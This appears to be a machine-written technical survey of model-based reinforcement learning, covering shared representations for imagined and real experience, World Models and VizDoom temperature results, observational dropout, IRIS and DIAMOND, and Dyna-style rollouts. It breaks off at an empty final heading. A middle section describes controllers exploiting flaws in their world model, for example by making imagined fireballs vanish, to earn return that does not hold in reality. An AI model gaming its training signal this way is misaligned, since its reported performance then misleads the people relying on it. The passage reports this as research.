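# Shared representations for imagined and real experience in model-based learning agents

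## What it means for imagined and real experience to share a representation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Model-based agents also learn to predict their surroundings, and they practise on these predictions, called imagined experience, as well as in the real world. Some designers send imagined and sensory inputs through the same networks, while others process imagined inputs separately. Sharing networks might make an agent more robust when conditions change after training, because whatever it practised in imagination would apply directly to sensory inputs. It might also make the agent more fragile, because a single fault would affect how it processes both kinds of input.

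### A robot, a block and a learned model

A robot arm has to push a wooden block across a table onto a painted square. The observation is a camera image taken at every time step, and the action is the motor command. The table, block and arm make up the environment, which determines what happens next. The robot receives a reward of 1 when the block reaches the square and 0 at every other step.

An agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns the current situation into an action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1. Many agents also train a value function, which estimates the return the policy will collect from a given situation. A block one push away from the square therefore has a higher value than a block at the far edge. Training should reinforce a push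 that moves the block to a higher-value position, even before any reward arrives.

Real pushes take time and wear out the arm, and a world model reduces the number the robot needs. A world model is a learned network that predicts the agent's next observation or state after an action. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan et al., 2026) defines it as a probability distribution p(s′, o′, r | s, a), which gives the chance of each next state s′, next observation o′ and reward r, given the current state s and action a. Feeding each prediction back in as the next starting point produces a rollout, a chain of imagined pushes. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) reserves the word "trajectory" for chains from the real environment. The robot can train its policy on rollouts, or plan with them by imagining several sequences of pushes and carrying out the one with the best predicted outcome.

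Many world models avoid raw images because even a 64 by 64 colour image holds 12,288 numbers, most of which describe the table. A network called an encoder compresses the image into a latent state, a much shorter vector that should keep the block's position and drop the grain of the wood. In the design Oh sets out, a running memory summarises the past, and the agent can obtain its latent state in two ways. The encoder computes an inferred state (or posterior) from the memory and the current image. The world model computes a predicted state (or prior) from the memory alone. During a rollout, only predicted states are available, because there is no camera image of an imagined push. The agent Dreamer uses this design.

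### Three degrees of sharing

Researchers can mean quite different things by "shared representation". At a minimum, imagined and real inputs have the same format, which lets one policy accept both but guarantees little else. For example, if the robot's inferred and predicted states each hold 320 numbers, a policy network with 320 inputs will accept either.

Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, measured how much information about obstacles a world model can lose when it predicts states. They trained a world model for a simulated car and a probe, a small network that estimates from the latent state whether an obstacle is ahead. They then applied the same frozen probe to inferred and predicted states. The probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a random obstacle scene above a random clear one (0.5 is guessing), was 0.85 for inferred states, 0.79 after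 one imagined step and 0.71 after fifteen. When they removed a set of avoidance aids that relied on the obstacles' true coordinates, the planner avoided none of the obstacles. The study covers a single trained model. The probe was also trained only on inferred states, so part of the drop may come from applying it to unfamiliar vectors, though that mismatch would not obviously grow with every further step, as the loss did.

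In a closer form of sharing, perception and imagination use the same encoder weights. If the world model generates images, the encoder that processes camera images also processes the generated ones. If the world model predicts latent states directly, its prediction errors help train the encoder that perception uses. *Combined Reinforcement Learning via Abstract Representations* (François-Lavet and Precup, 2019) describes an agent of the second kind, called CRAR. One encoder feeds its value function, reward predictor and transition predictor, and the errors of all three adjust the encoder's weights.

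A model can use the same weights for imagined and real experience and still represent the two differently. In *ATM*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared real and predicted transitions in one latent space. Both start from the same encoded state, but the real transition ends in the encoding of the next observation and the predicted one ends in the world model's forecast. For each type, they trained a decoder to recover the action from the transition. In the block example, the decoder would have to infer which way the arm had pushed from the latent states before and after the push. They then tested each decoder on both types, which gave four error figures. With some world models, a decoder could recover the action very easily from predicted transitions but did badly on real ones. Their explanation is that the prediction network receives the action as an input, so its output can contain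 traces of the action that are absent from real transitions. Planning success correlated substantially better with how easily a decoder could recover actions from real transitions than with ordinary prediction error.

Matched feature distributions are a stricter requirement. Over many pushes, the feature vectors from imagined experience should have the same distribution as those from real experience. Feature alignment trains for this, for example by penalising a statistical distance between the two distributions, or by training a classifier to tell the vectors apart while the encoder learns to make the classifier fail. Two encoders with separate weights can meet this requirement, so it is a different property from having common weights. Matching distributions also don't guarantee that a vector has the same meaning in imagined and real experience. The vector for "block at the left edge" in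 imagination could be the same one the real encoder uses for "block at the right edge", and the overall statistics would still agree.

### Whether features reveal their source

A designer also has to decide whether the features should show where an input came from. The degree to which they show this is called domain discernibility. A simple way to measure it is to train a classifier to predict the source from the features and check its accuracy.

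The clearest account of why this matters comes from robots that learn by imitation. Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, studied policies that learn from a few real demonstrations and many simulated ones. They showed that the ideal policy under such training blends the two sets, and that the real data receive the weight

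w·p(real) / [w·p(real) + (1 − w)·p(sim)],

where w is the emphasis that training puts on real data, and each p measures how closely the current features and candidate action resemble the examples in that set. If real and simulated features lie far apart, p(sim) is close to zero whenever the robot faces a real scene. The weight on real data goes to 1 and the simulated demonstrations contribute nothing. If the features overlap completely, the policy has no means of telling which set applies, and it wavers between the push that works in simulation and the push that works on the table. The useful region lies in between, where features are close enough for the policy to borrow from simulation and distinct enough for it to correct what it borrows.

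Lei and colleagues found that a two-layer classifier could almost always tell real features from simulated ones, even in policies where the two looked well aligned. This suggests that representations can be partly shared while still differing by source. Their simulator was hand-built, though, not a learned world model. It is a reasonable guess that the result also holds for imagined experience, but this needs a separate test because imagined experience has its own faults, such as detail that fades with each step.

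### The model gap and deployment shift

The robot's training can go wrong in two ways that are easy to confuse. The model gap is the difference between imagined and real experience of the same, unchanged environment. The fading obstacle signal in the simulated car is an example, because the road stayed the same and the obstacle disappeared only from the imagined version. Deployment shift is a change in the environment itself between training and use.

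Theory says a good deal about the model gap. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, set out the simulation lemma, which bounds how far a policy's value inside the model can stray from its value in the real environment. If the model predicts rewards perfectly and its predicted transition probabilities are off by at most ε, the difference is at most

γ·ε·R / [2(1 − γ)²],

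where R is the largest possible reward. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that matter to the agent, and it enters the bound squared. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 stretches the horizon from 10 steps to 100 and multiplies the bound by 110. This is why some agents keep their rollouts under about ten steps.

For deployment shift the standard vocabulary comes from Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a family of environments, each picked out by a context that stays fixed during an episode. The context can alter what the agent observes, how the world responds to actions, or what earns reward. These possibilities give three kinds of shift:

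- **Appearance:** somebody paints the table black or dims the lights, and the block moves as before.
- **Physics:** somebody fills the block with lead or waxes the table, and the camera image hardly changes. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization (2025)* uses a setting of this kind, in which gravity or friction varies and the reward function stays the same.
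- **Task:** the robot must now push the block to a different square, or off the table.

An agent can close the model gap and still fail under any of these shifts. Suppose the robot's imagined pushes match its real ones perfectly on the original table. Its world model will predict the light wooden block's motion accurately but will be wrong on every push of the lead block. On the black table, the encoder may put the block in the wrong place, and every rollout will then start from that error. For a fixed policy, the difference between its value in the model and its value in the changed environment is at most the difference between the model and the training environment plus the difference between the training environment and the changed one. Better agreement between imagination and training reduces only the first term. A task shift is somewhat different, since a model of how blocks move stays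 valid when the target moves. An agent that plans can reuse the model with a new reward, while a policy trained for the old square has to be retrained.

The usual way of testing agents makes the two easy to confuse. Kirk and colleagues point out that popular benchmarks such as the Atari games test a policy in exactly the environment it was trained in, and that policies with good scores there often fail on slightly altered versions. A model-based agent that does well on such a benchmark has coped with its model gap, but we can't tell from its score whether it would cope with a change like the black table.

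### Reasons to share and reasons to separate

The main argument for sharing a representation is that skills learned in imagination then transfer to real experience without extra training. If an imagined block near the square and a real block near the square produce nearly the same latent state, an update that improves the policy on one also improves it on the other. François-Lavet and Precup add that features which must support both value estimates and predictions are less likely to depend on quirks that help with only one of them.

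They also tested whether a stable latent state helps when appearance changes. Halfway through training on maze tasks, they replaced every image with its negative. They then used 100 images to retrain the encoder to give each negative the same latent state as the original image. The other networks needed no retraining. This shows how far the rest of an agent can depend on the latent state alone, but the encoder was trained on matched pairs of old and new images, which a robot facing an unexpected black table would not have.

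Another argument for sharing is that the encoder trains on a wider range of situations, because the world model can generate pushes that the arm never made. How much this variety helps under deployment shift depends on where it comes from. A model that has learned only from a light block on a pale table will mostly generate new arrangements of that block on that table. These cover more block positions, but there is no obvious reason why the model would generate a lead block or a black table.

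A shared representation can carry the same error into both perception and imagination. If glare on the lens makes the encoder lose the block, the inferred state lacks the block, and so does every rollout that starts from it. Comparing perception with imagination then does not reveal the error, because the two agree. Kwon and colleagues found a related failure in their simulated car, whose planner estimated its uncertainty from the disagreement among five prediction networks that worked from the same latent state. As a detector of obstacles, that disagreement scored an AUC of 0.52, close to chance, because the five networks lost the obstacle in the same way. A separate path for imagined futures, as in Imagination-Augmented Agents, might at least avoid repeating the error, so that a comparison could reveal it.

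Sharing can also erase differences that matter. If prediction error were CRAR's only training signal, the best encoder would map every image to the same vector, since a state that never changes is perfectly predictable. The other training signals prevent total collapse, but François-Lavet and Precup still saw pressure to discard information, mainly about situations many steps away from any reward, so they added a penalty that pushes the latent states of different situations apart. Feature alignment carries a similar risk because it removes whatever distinguishes imagined from real inputs. This helps when the difference is a blur in the imagined image, but does harm when the imagined block slides more easily than the real one. Much of the disagreement over sharing is about which kind of difference predominates, which may well vary between robots.

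### Imagery and perception in people

Human vision appears to rely on much of the same system for seeing and imagining, while still having a way to tell the two apart. *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* (Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea, 2026) argues that a separate imagination system would have to duplicate everything that perception has learned, whereas reusing the perceptual system is efficient but creates the problem of sorting imagined from real. Recordings from epilepsy patients support the idea of reuse. *A neuronal basis for mental imagery* (Fleming and Dijkstra, 2026) reports that about 40% of the object-tuned neurons in one visual area became active again when patients imagined objects, yet a decoder could separate seen from imagined objects using only a few neurons. Nadine Dijkstra and colleagues described a possible signal for this sorting in the journal *Neuron* in 2025.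 In their experiment, recounted in Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality, And When It Fails*, 26 people looked for a faint pattern in visual noise while they imagined a pattern. The strength of activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual region on the underside of the brain, predicted whether they judged the pattern to be real. That activity is usually weaker in imagery than in perception, and people who vividly imagined the pattern they were looking for were more likely to report it when the screen showed only noise. Causation is still unproven because, according to Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*, the researchers have yet to stimulate the region and see whether judgements change. The parallel with artificial agents is also limited, since none of these experiments tested how people cope when the world changes.

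### What good evidence requires

To show that sharing makes an agent robust, an experiment has to vary the sharing, hold everything else fixed and test the agent under a deployment shift. For the block-pushing robot, that means comparing at least two versions with the same real data, number of rollouts and policy network. One version uses a single encoder for imagined and real inputs, and the other uses a separate encoder for each. The second encoder adds capacity, and each of the two trains on less data than the single one did, so the researchers also need a version that controls for size. They should also confirm that separating the encoders changed the features, by measuring the distance between the imagined and real features and training a classifier to tell them apart.

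Both versions then need to be tested on the original table and on a changed one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sharing robot succeeds in 90% of attempts on the original table and 70% on the black one, while the separate version manages 80% and 60%. Sharing has improved learning in general, but there is no sign that it adds resistance to the shift, because both versions lose 20 percentage points when the table changes. Kirk and colleagues call the drop from training to test performance the generalisation gap, and they caution against relying on it alone, because a robot that pushes at random has a gap of zero. The results should include both the gap and the success rate on the changed table, for each kind of shift separately and over several training runs.

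Lei and colleagues come close to this design. They built target environments that differed from the source in appearance, physics or both, and in one test they trained the features of the two sources apart to see whether success would fall. This is much better evidence than a correlation between alignment and success. But their policies also trained on 50 demonstrations from each target environment, so the experiments show how well a robot uses a little data from changed conditions, not how well it would handle a change absent from its training data.

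## World Models and observational dropout: policies that act on their model's output

An agent can practise in imagination only if its policy accepts imagined inputs. The simplest way to ensure this is to have the world model produce the same kind of input that the policy gets from its sensors. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) described such an agent, whose policy learned a video game entirely from imagined experience and then played the real game. *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (Freeman, Metz and Ha, 2019) went further and mixed real and imagined inputs within a single episode, without indicating to the policy which was which. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) still calls the three modules of the 2018 agent the standard formulation of a world model.

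### An image compressor, a memory and a controller

Ha and Schmidhuber trained the three parts of their agent one after another. The image compressor, V, is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder turns each image into a latent state, or code, z, and its decoder rebuilds the image from the code. Training reduces the difference between the original and rebuilt images. It also pulls the codes towards a bell-curve distribution, which makes the agent more tolerant of unrealistic codes.

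The memory network, M, is a recurrent network, meaning that it carries a running summary h of the past from one step to the next. From the current code, the action and this summary, it predicts the next code as a probability distribution:

P(z(t+1) | a(t), z(t), h(t)).

The distribution is a mixture of five bell curves, which suits games where an event either happens or doesn't, such as a monster firing.

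The policy is the controller, C, a single linear layer: a(t) = W·[z(t), h(t)] + b. For a car-racing game, it takes 32 numbers from the code, z(t), and 256 from the memory, h(t), and produces three outputs (steering, acceleration and braking). It therefore has 867 parameters, compared with more than four million in V. An evolution strategy sets C's parameters by trying 64 variants at a time, scoring each over 16 games and sampling the next variants near the better ones.

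During real play, V encodes the camera frame, C uses the code and M's memory to choose an action, and M updates its memory. During imagined play, M samples a code from its prediction and feeds it to C in place of V's output. The predicted code has the same length as an observed one, and each number in it should have the same meaning because M learned by predicting V's codes. C therefore needs no new inputs or weights.

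This is more than a common format, but it isn't the closest kind of sharing. The imagined and real codes belong to one code space, and M and C operate in both settings. V was already fixed when M began to learn, however, so M's prediction errors never adjusted the encoder, as they do in CRAR. Nothing forces the two sets of codes to have the same distribution either, so their similarity depends on how well M predicts. (Dreamer later trained its policy on latent rollouts too, with an encoder that learns together with the predictor.)

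The memory was useful even without imagined practice. In the car-racing game, where C trained in the real environment, a controller that received only the code scored 632 ± 251 and wobbled off the track at sharp corners. Adding a hidden layer raised the score to 788 ± 141. With the memory as an input, the linear controller scored 906 ± 21, above the 900 required to solve the game. Some of a world model's value can therefore come from the features it gives the policy, independent of rollouts.

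### Learning to dodge imagined fireballs

The experiment on imagined practice used VizDoom, a research platform built on the shooting game Doom. In its Take Cover task, monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs and the agent moves left or right to avoid them. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task.

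Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and used them to train V and then M. For this task, M also predicted whether the agent would die at the next step, so that an imagined game could end. They then trained C entirely on codes drawn from M. This required neither the game engine nor V, because the imagined game consisted of codes, not images. Finally, they put C into the real game, with V supplying the codes again.

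A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how random the imagined game is. At τ = 1, M draws codes according to the probabilities it has learned. A lower temperature makes M draw the most likely outcome more often, while a higher one makes unlikely outcomes more common. Sampling at temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. As an invented example, suppose M gives a 10% chance that a monster starts to fire. At τ = 1.15 that chance rises to about 13%. At τ = 0.5 it falls to about 1%, and at τ = 0.1 it is less than one in a billion.

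The controllers trained at different temperatures had very different fates in the real game:

| Temperature during training | Steps survived in imagination | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy, for comparison | – | 210 ± 108 |

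At the lowest temperature, the controller played almost perfectly in the imagined game and slightly worse than random in the real one. As the temperature rose to τ = 1.15, the imagined score fell by more than half and the real score rose more than fivefold. At τ = 1.30, the imagined game was too hard to learn much from, although the resulting controller took fewer risks and its scores varied less. The best entry on the public leaderboard at the time scored 820 ± 58.

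The effect at low temperatures is so large that there is little doubt it is real. The comparison between 1.00 and 1.15 is less certain because the spreads measure variation between games, not between training runs, and a second controller trained at either temperature might have scored differently. Although the controller was trained wholly in imagination, finding the best temperature required testing in the real game, since someone who saw only the imagined scores would have chosen τ = 0.10. Ha and Schmidhuber also did not train a controller in the real VizDoom game, so we can't tell how much training in imagination reduced performance.

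### How a controller exploits its world model

At τ = 0.10, the monsters in the imagined game never fired, whatever the controller did, because M never sampled from the part of the mixture in which fireballs form. The controller failed partly because it had nothing to dodge during training and so didn't learn to dodge.

In early experiments the controller also exploited faults in M. It moved in ways that kept the monsters from firing or made fireballs disappear as they began to form. This is model exploitation, in which training finds behaviour that earns a high return in the world model because the model is wrong. The controller's access to M's memory made such behaviour easier to find, like reading a game engine's internal state while playing the game. M's training data probably contributed too, because it came only from random play. An improving controller reaches situations that random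 play seldom produces, where M's predictions are less reliable.

A higher temperature makes these tricks less dependable. If a certain movement dissolves one fireball but not the next, a controller that relies on it soon dies, while dodging works against both. More randomness also brings back rare events and makes the imagined game harder than the real one. The results in the table don't show which of these explanations is right, and all of them may be true.

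Wellmer and Kwok (2021), in *Dropout's Dream Land*, put the randomness into the world model. They applied dropout to the memory network, switching off random units at every imagined step so that the controller faced slightly different game rules each time. A single round of their evolution strategy could involve more than a million variants. They had to train the memory network with dropout too, because otherwise the variants would not have represented the same task. They reported better transfer than their baselines, but the temperature-tuned VizDoom score from 2018 remained higher than theirs.

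Even a highly accurate world model would generally still have this problem, according to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026). The paper defines a model as exploitable if some policy π has a higher expected return than another policy π′ in the model but a lower one in reality. The fireball trick seems to fit this definition, since it would have a higher expected return than honest dodging in the imagined game and a lower one in the real game. The main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions. If an agent can choose among all small variations of some policy, every imperfect model is exploitable, except in degenerate cases such as when the ranking of all policies is exactly the same in the model as in reality.

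The proof compares, at each policy, the direction of adjustment that raises the return fastest in the model with the direction that raises it fastest in reality. If these directions agree everywhere, all policies rank in the same order in the model and in reality. If they differ anywhere, some small adjustment raises the return in the model but lowers it in reality, and the policies before and after that adjustment are an exploitable pair.

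The theorem shows that such pairs exist, not that training will find them or that the loss will be large. For large losses the paper derives a safe horizon. Suppose each reward lies between 0 and 1, and the model's transition probabilities are off by at most δ. The model and reality can't both disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε as long as

1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ).

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the guarantee holds for an effective horizon of less than ten steps. This is consistent with the simulation lemma, which implies that rollouts should be kept short, but a VizDoom game can last up to 2,100 steps. The controller trained at τ = 1.15 still did well, which is possible because the guarantee describes the worst case.

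Recent work suggests that exploitation can be very hard to detect using the model alone. Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, trained a policy for a battle game with ten heroes and 206 units on imagined episodes of 1,400 steps. Before the final method was in place, further training repeatedly cut the policy's wins from about 30 in 60 real games to between zero and eight within four to six updates, and no quantity measured in imagination tracked the decline. The policy was learning to avoid fights, partly because the model gave too much reward for safe play.

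Kieto used real games to correct the model, instead of adding noise as Ha and Schmidhuber had. It kept retraining the world model on the policy's latest games and penalized the policy for moving away from the version that had won real games most often. From one side of the map, the policy's win rate in real games rose from 0% with imagined training alone to 70.2%. It stayed at 0% from the other side, where the game's built-in opponent also loses every game against itself. The imagined scores in the VizDoom table can likewise be a misleading guide to the real ones.

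### Observational dropout

In the VizDoom experiment, imagined and real codes never met in the same game. Freeman and colleagues brought them together. In their method, observational dropout, the agent acts in the real environment but receives the real observation only with probability p, the peek probability. At every other step it receives its own model's prediction. If o is the real observation, õ the observation that the policy receives, a its action and M the model, the rule is

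- with probability p: õ(t+1) = o(t+1)
- with probability 1 − p: õ(t+1) = M(õ(t), a(t)).

The equation printed in the paper has its inequality reversed, but the text makes clear that p is the chance of a real observation. M starts from õ(t) rather than o(t), so errors build up until a real observation resets them.

Take the block-pushing robot again. Suppose that every push moves the block 10 cm, that the model predicts 8 cm, and that the robot happens to get real observations after the first and fourth pushes:

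| Push | Real position | Source of the observation | Position the policy receives | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 cm | real | 10 cm | 0 cm |
| 2 | 20 cm | model | 18 cm | 2 cm |
| 3 | 30 cm | model | 26 cm | 4 cm |
| 4 | 40 cm | real | 40 cm | 0 cm |
| 5 | 50 cm | model | 48 cm | 2 cm |

The policy gets no label showing whether a number came from the model or the camera, so it has to treat "26 cm" the same way in either case. That makes this a very strict form of shared input.

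Freeman and colleagues trained the policy and the model, M, together, using a population-based search to increase the reward that the agent collected in the real environment. The search does not penalize M for wrong predictions, so M learns to predict only if predictions help the policy act well. M could, in principle, learn a code that an observer can't interpret. To discourage this, they mostly kept the policy networks small.

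One test task was a cart that has to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. The agent still solved this task when it saw 10% of the frames, and at p = 5% it solved it half the time. In the car-racing game, which again used codes from an image compressor, the agent could still drive around the track when it saw 30% of the frames. The models' predictions were recognisable. At p = 10%, the racing model predicted small movements of the car and some upcoming bends, but it also predicted a bend that didn't exist, an error that lasted until the next real frame corrected it.

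The same method gave patchier models in a grid world where the agent collected apples and avoided fires. One typical model reliably predicted what the agent would see after moving down or right, but not after moving up or left, though the agent could still do its task with this model. The network's structure mattered more than its size. A convolutional model, which applies the same small rule at every square, did better with 1,201 parameters than a fully connected model did with 10,650.

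### How good the resulting models were

A policy that copes with missing frames might be relying on its model, or it might just be good at acting on poor information. To find out which, Freeman and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside the finished cart-pole models, then tested those policies on the real cart. Runs with p of roughly 3 to 5% produced the best models for training policies. Some of the new policies swung the real pole up and held it for a while before it fell. When the agent saw most frames, it did not need a model and did not develop a useful one.

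For car racing, a linear controller was trained only on the activity of each frozen model's ten hidden units. Average scores were highest for models trained with p near 40%. When the agent saw more real frames during model training, it relied too little on the model. With far fewer, it lost track of the road, which it could not predict. The best controller scored close to the best published results of the time.

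They also compared their cart-pole models with a conventional model, trained to predict the next observation using data gathered while an ordinary agent learned the task. At the same size, the models from observational dropout were better for training new policies, but the advantage disappeared when the conventional model was made ten times wider. Observational dropout therefore seems to help small models, which can't represent everything and may do better by representing mainly what the task requires. The exact size of the small models is uncertain because the main text gives 120 units and the appendix gives 30. The two kinds of model also learned from different data.

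A model can be surprisingly wrong and still produce a good policy. The paper illustrates this with the easier task of keeping an upright pole balanced. Let θ be the pole's angle from the vertical, θ′ its rate of change and θ″ its acceleration. If the controller pushes with a force u₁θ + u₂θ′, then for small angles

θ″ = (g/L + u₁/(mL))·θ + (u₂/(mL))·θ′,

where g is gravity, L the length of the pole and m the mass of the cart. The pole settles upright whenever both brackets are negative. Strong enough corrections achieve this for many values of g, L and m, so a controller tuned on a model with random numbers in place of the true ones will often balance the real pole. Successful transfer is therefore weak evidence that a world model is accurate. The task may just be forgiving.

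Freeman and colleagues varied how often the policy saw a real frame, but not whether it knew which frames were real, so we don't know whether hiding the source helped or hurt. A label would help in some situations. For example, a robot that has gone ten steps without a real observation might do well to slow down, but it can't know to do so if it can't tell imagined observations from real ones.

*Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) takes this more cautious approach with robots that follow written instructions. When an outside camera fails, a world model predicts both the missing view and the view from a working camera on the robot's wrist. The system compares the predicted wrist view with the real one. While the two agree, the policy receives the predicted outside view. Once the prediction becomes unreliable, the policy instead receives an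 input marking that view as missing, which it has learned to handle in training.

A world model can also be trained with some inputs withheld and nothing put in their place. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) describes agents for six navigation and driving tasks whose world models were trained with a random part of the input masked. Compared with agents trained normally, they learned more slowly at first but ended with similar or slightly better scores and less variation. This suggests that part of the benefit of observational dropout might come from exposure to missing inputs rather than from the shared use of imagined frames, though nobody has compared the two directly.

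### What the policy sees in IRIS and DIAMOND

Once world models could generate convincing images, designers also had to choose whether the policy should see real frames unaltered or only after they had passed through the model's compression. Two agents for Atari games, from overlapping teams, made opposite choices.

Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret (2022) introduced IRIS in *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models*. Its autoencoder turns each frame into 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 512, and a transformer predicts the tokens of the next frame. In imagination, a decoder turns the predicted tokens into an image for the policy. In the real game, IRIS also encodes and decodes every frame before passing it to the policy, so that the policy gets the same kind of input as in imagination.

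This removes one source of mismatch, but it exposes the policy to the compressor's mistakes in both imagined and real experience. In the game Alien, the version with 16 tokens per frame often erased the player's character and put rewards in the wrong place. A policy can't learn to steer a character that is missing from both imagined and real frames. With 64 tokens per frame, the reconstructions improved, and scores rose by 36% in Alien, 121% in Asterix and 432% in BankHeist. These gains show that a poor shared representation hurts performance. They are weaker evidence that sharing helps, because Micheli and colleagues did not report a version whose policy acted on raw frames.

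*Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley and colleagues, 2024) introduces DIAMOND, an agent whose world model is a diffusion model. This model starts from random noise and removes the noise in a few steps to produce the next frame. The policy trains on these generated frames, but in the real game it acts on the raw frames, without passing them through the world model. The same policy network processes both, so the design depends on the generated frames looking enough like real ones.

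DIAMOND's generated frames looked better than those of IRIS. In Asterix, IRIS sometimes turned an enemy into a reward and back again over consecutive frames, a serious fault because the policy is supposed to chase rewards and avoid enemies. DIAMOND showed no such changes in the comparison, and it scored 3,699 in that game against 854 for IRIS. The benchmark covered 26 games and allowed about two hours of play in each. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player, DIAMOND averaged 1.46 and IRIS 1.05.

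Later agents have superseded these results. *JEDI* (2026), for example, started from DIAMOND and moved the policy's image encoder into the world model, so that the diffusion process generates latent states instead of images. The comparison between IRIS and DIAMOND could not settle which input is better for a policy, because the two agents also had different world models and DIAMOND did much worse than IRIS in some games, such as Demon Attack. The results do show that a policy can go from generated images to raw ones without an extra step to make them match, provided the generator keeps the details that matter.

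### The environment stayed the same

All of these agents faced a model gap. The VizDoom controller moved from an imagined room to the real room that had supplied the training data, with the same monsters and fireballs. The temperature setting affected only the imagined room. The racing game generates a new track for each trial, but it uses the same generator in training and testing. Observational dropout withholds some observations, which is a real hazard for a robot, but the policy trained with the same kind of missing observations that it later faced.

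Training in a noisy imagined game might also prepare a controller for changes in the real one. If imagined fireballs wander more than real ones, the controller could learn to keep a wider distance, which might help if the real fireballs became faster. This would be easy to test by speeding up the real fireballs, running the τ = 1.00 and τ = 1.15 controllers without retraining, and comparing how much performance each loses. Changing the look of the walls would pose a different problem, because it affects V, which has seen only the old walls, while the temperature acts on M's predictions.

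Observational dropout will probably cause problems when the physics changes. If someone fills the robot's block with lead so that each push moves it 3 cm, the model will still predict 8 cm. With the same pattern of observations as before, the policy receives positions of 3, 11, 19, 12 and 20 cm, when the block is really at 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 cm. The largest error grows from 4 cm to 10 cm. A policy that had learned to act with few real frames would spend more of its time acting on these outdated predictions than one that always used its camera. The balancing pole is a partial exception because a strong enough controller can balance many different poles, but that tolerance comes from the task and would be the same without a world model.

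In every experiment, the same policy network processed imagined and real inputs. The temperature changed how random the imagined inputs were, and the peek probability changed how often they appeared. None of the experiments included an otherwise identical agent with separate networks for the two kinds of input.

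## Dyna-style agents: how errors in imagined states reach real decisions

The VizDoom controller learned only from imagined experience. A Dyna-style agent uses both imagined and real transitions to update the same value function or policy. The agent therefore needs less real experience, but a mistake about an imagined situation can change what it does in a real one.

### The Dyna loop

Richard Sutton introduced Dyna in 1990. In its simplest form, the agent keeps a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, which estimates the return after taking that action. Each time step has four parts:

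1. The agent takes action a in state s and observes the reward r and the next state s′.
2. It moves its estimate towards what it has just observed: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].
3. It trains its world model on the same transition.
4. It picks a state it has visited and an action, gets a reward and next state from the model, and applies the formula from part 2 to this imagined transition. It usually repeats this many times.

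The learning rate α sets the size of each change, and the target, r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), uses the best action available in s′. An agent that skips parts 3 and 4 is doing Q-learning, a standard model-free method. In a maze described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Q-learning needed 531,000 steps of experience to find the best policy. Dyna needed 62,000 steps but made almost six times as many updates as Q-learning.

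The agent could instead replay stored real transitions in part 4. *Organizing Experience* points out that this avoids model errors. A rollout, by contrast, can end in a state that matches no real state.

### Why a model fails on its own predictions

Suppose every push moves the robot's block exactly 10 cm, so all positions in the training data are multiples of 10 cm. From these real positions, the model predicts 1 cm too far. It has no data about other positions. Suppose that from those, it doubles any error in its input and adds the usual 1 cm.

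| Push | Real position | Prediction from the previous real position | Prediction in a rollout | Rollout error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 cm | 11 cm | 11 cm | 1 cm |
| 2 | 20 cm | 21 cm | 23 cm | 3 cm |
| 3 | 30 cm | 31 cm | 37 cm | 7 cm |

Testing the model one push at a time would give an error of 1 cm each time. The rollout goes wrong because its second input, 11 cm, is unlike anything in the training data.

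Talvitie (2014), in *Model Regularization for Stable Sample Rollouts*, showed that a small flaw in a model can lead to poor decisions. In a game called Mini-Golf, the agent must time its hit so that the ball crosses a pit while a sliding cover is in place. The model predicts each pixel from the pixels around it. A neighbourhood nine pixels wide is enough for perfect predictions, but one seven pixels wide doesn't show whether the ball is about to bounce off a wall. In a rollout, the narrower model eventually draws a stray black pixel beside the ball. No real image contains such a pixel, so the model makes further mistakes around it, and soon the ball is unrecognisable. An agent that planned with this model did no better than one that acted at random.

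Talvitie's remedy, hallucinated replay, changes the model's training data. It takes a stored real sequence, replaces part of the model's input with the model's own prediction, and keeps the real next observation as the target. In the block example, it adds a training pair with 11 cm as the input and 20 cm, the block's real position after the second push, as the target. A model that learns from such pairs might predict 11, 21 and 31 cm, keeping the error at 1 cm.

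Talvitie tried replacing only the latest observation, replacing one of the last two, and replacing a whole run of recent observations with a rollout. All three led to nearly perfect play with the narrow model, and replacing one of the last two observations worked best. The models' one-step predictions were no more accurate than before, and in one version they were much worse. The stray pixel still appeared, but the model had learned that lone black pixels turn white.

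In another version of the game, a digit on the screen showed the final score. A model trained only on real images learned to predict the reward from this digit, but it couldn't draw the digit reliably in rollouts, so planning failed. With hallucinated replay, the model learned to rely on the ball's position instead. So a feature that is informative in real experience can be useless in imagination, even when the same network processes both.

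### Self-correcting models and their guarantee

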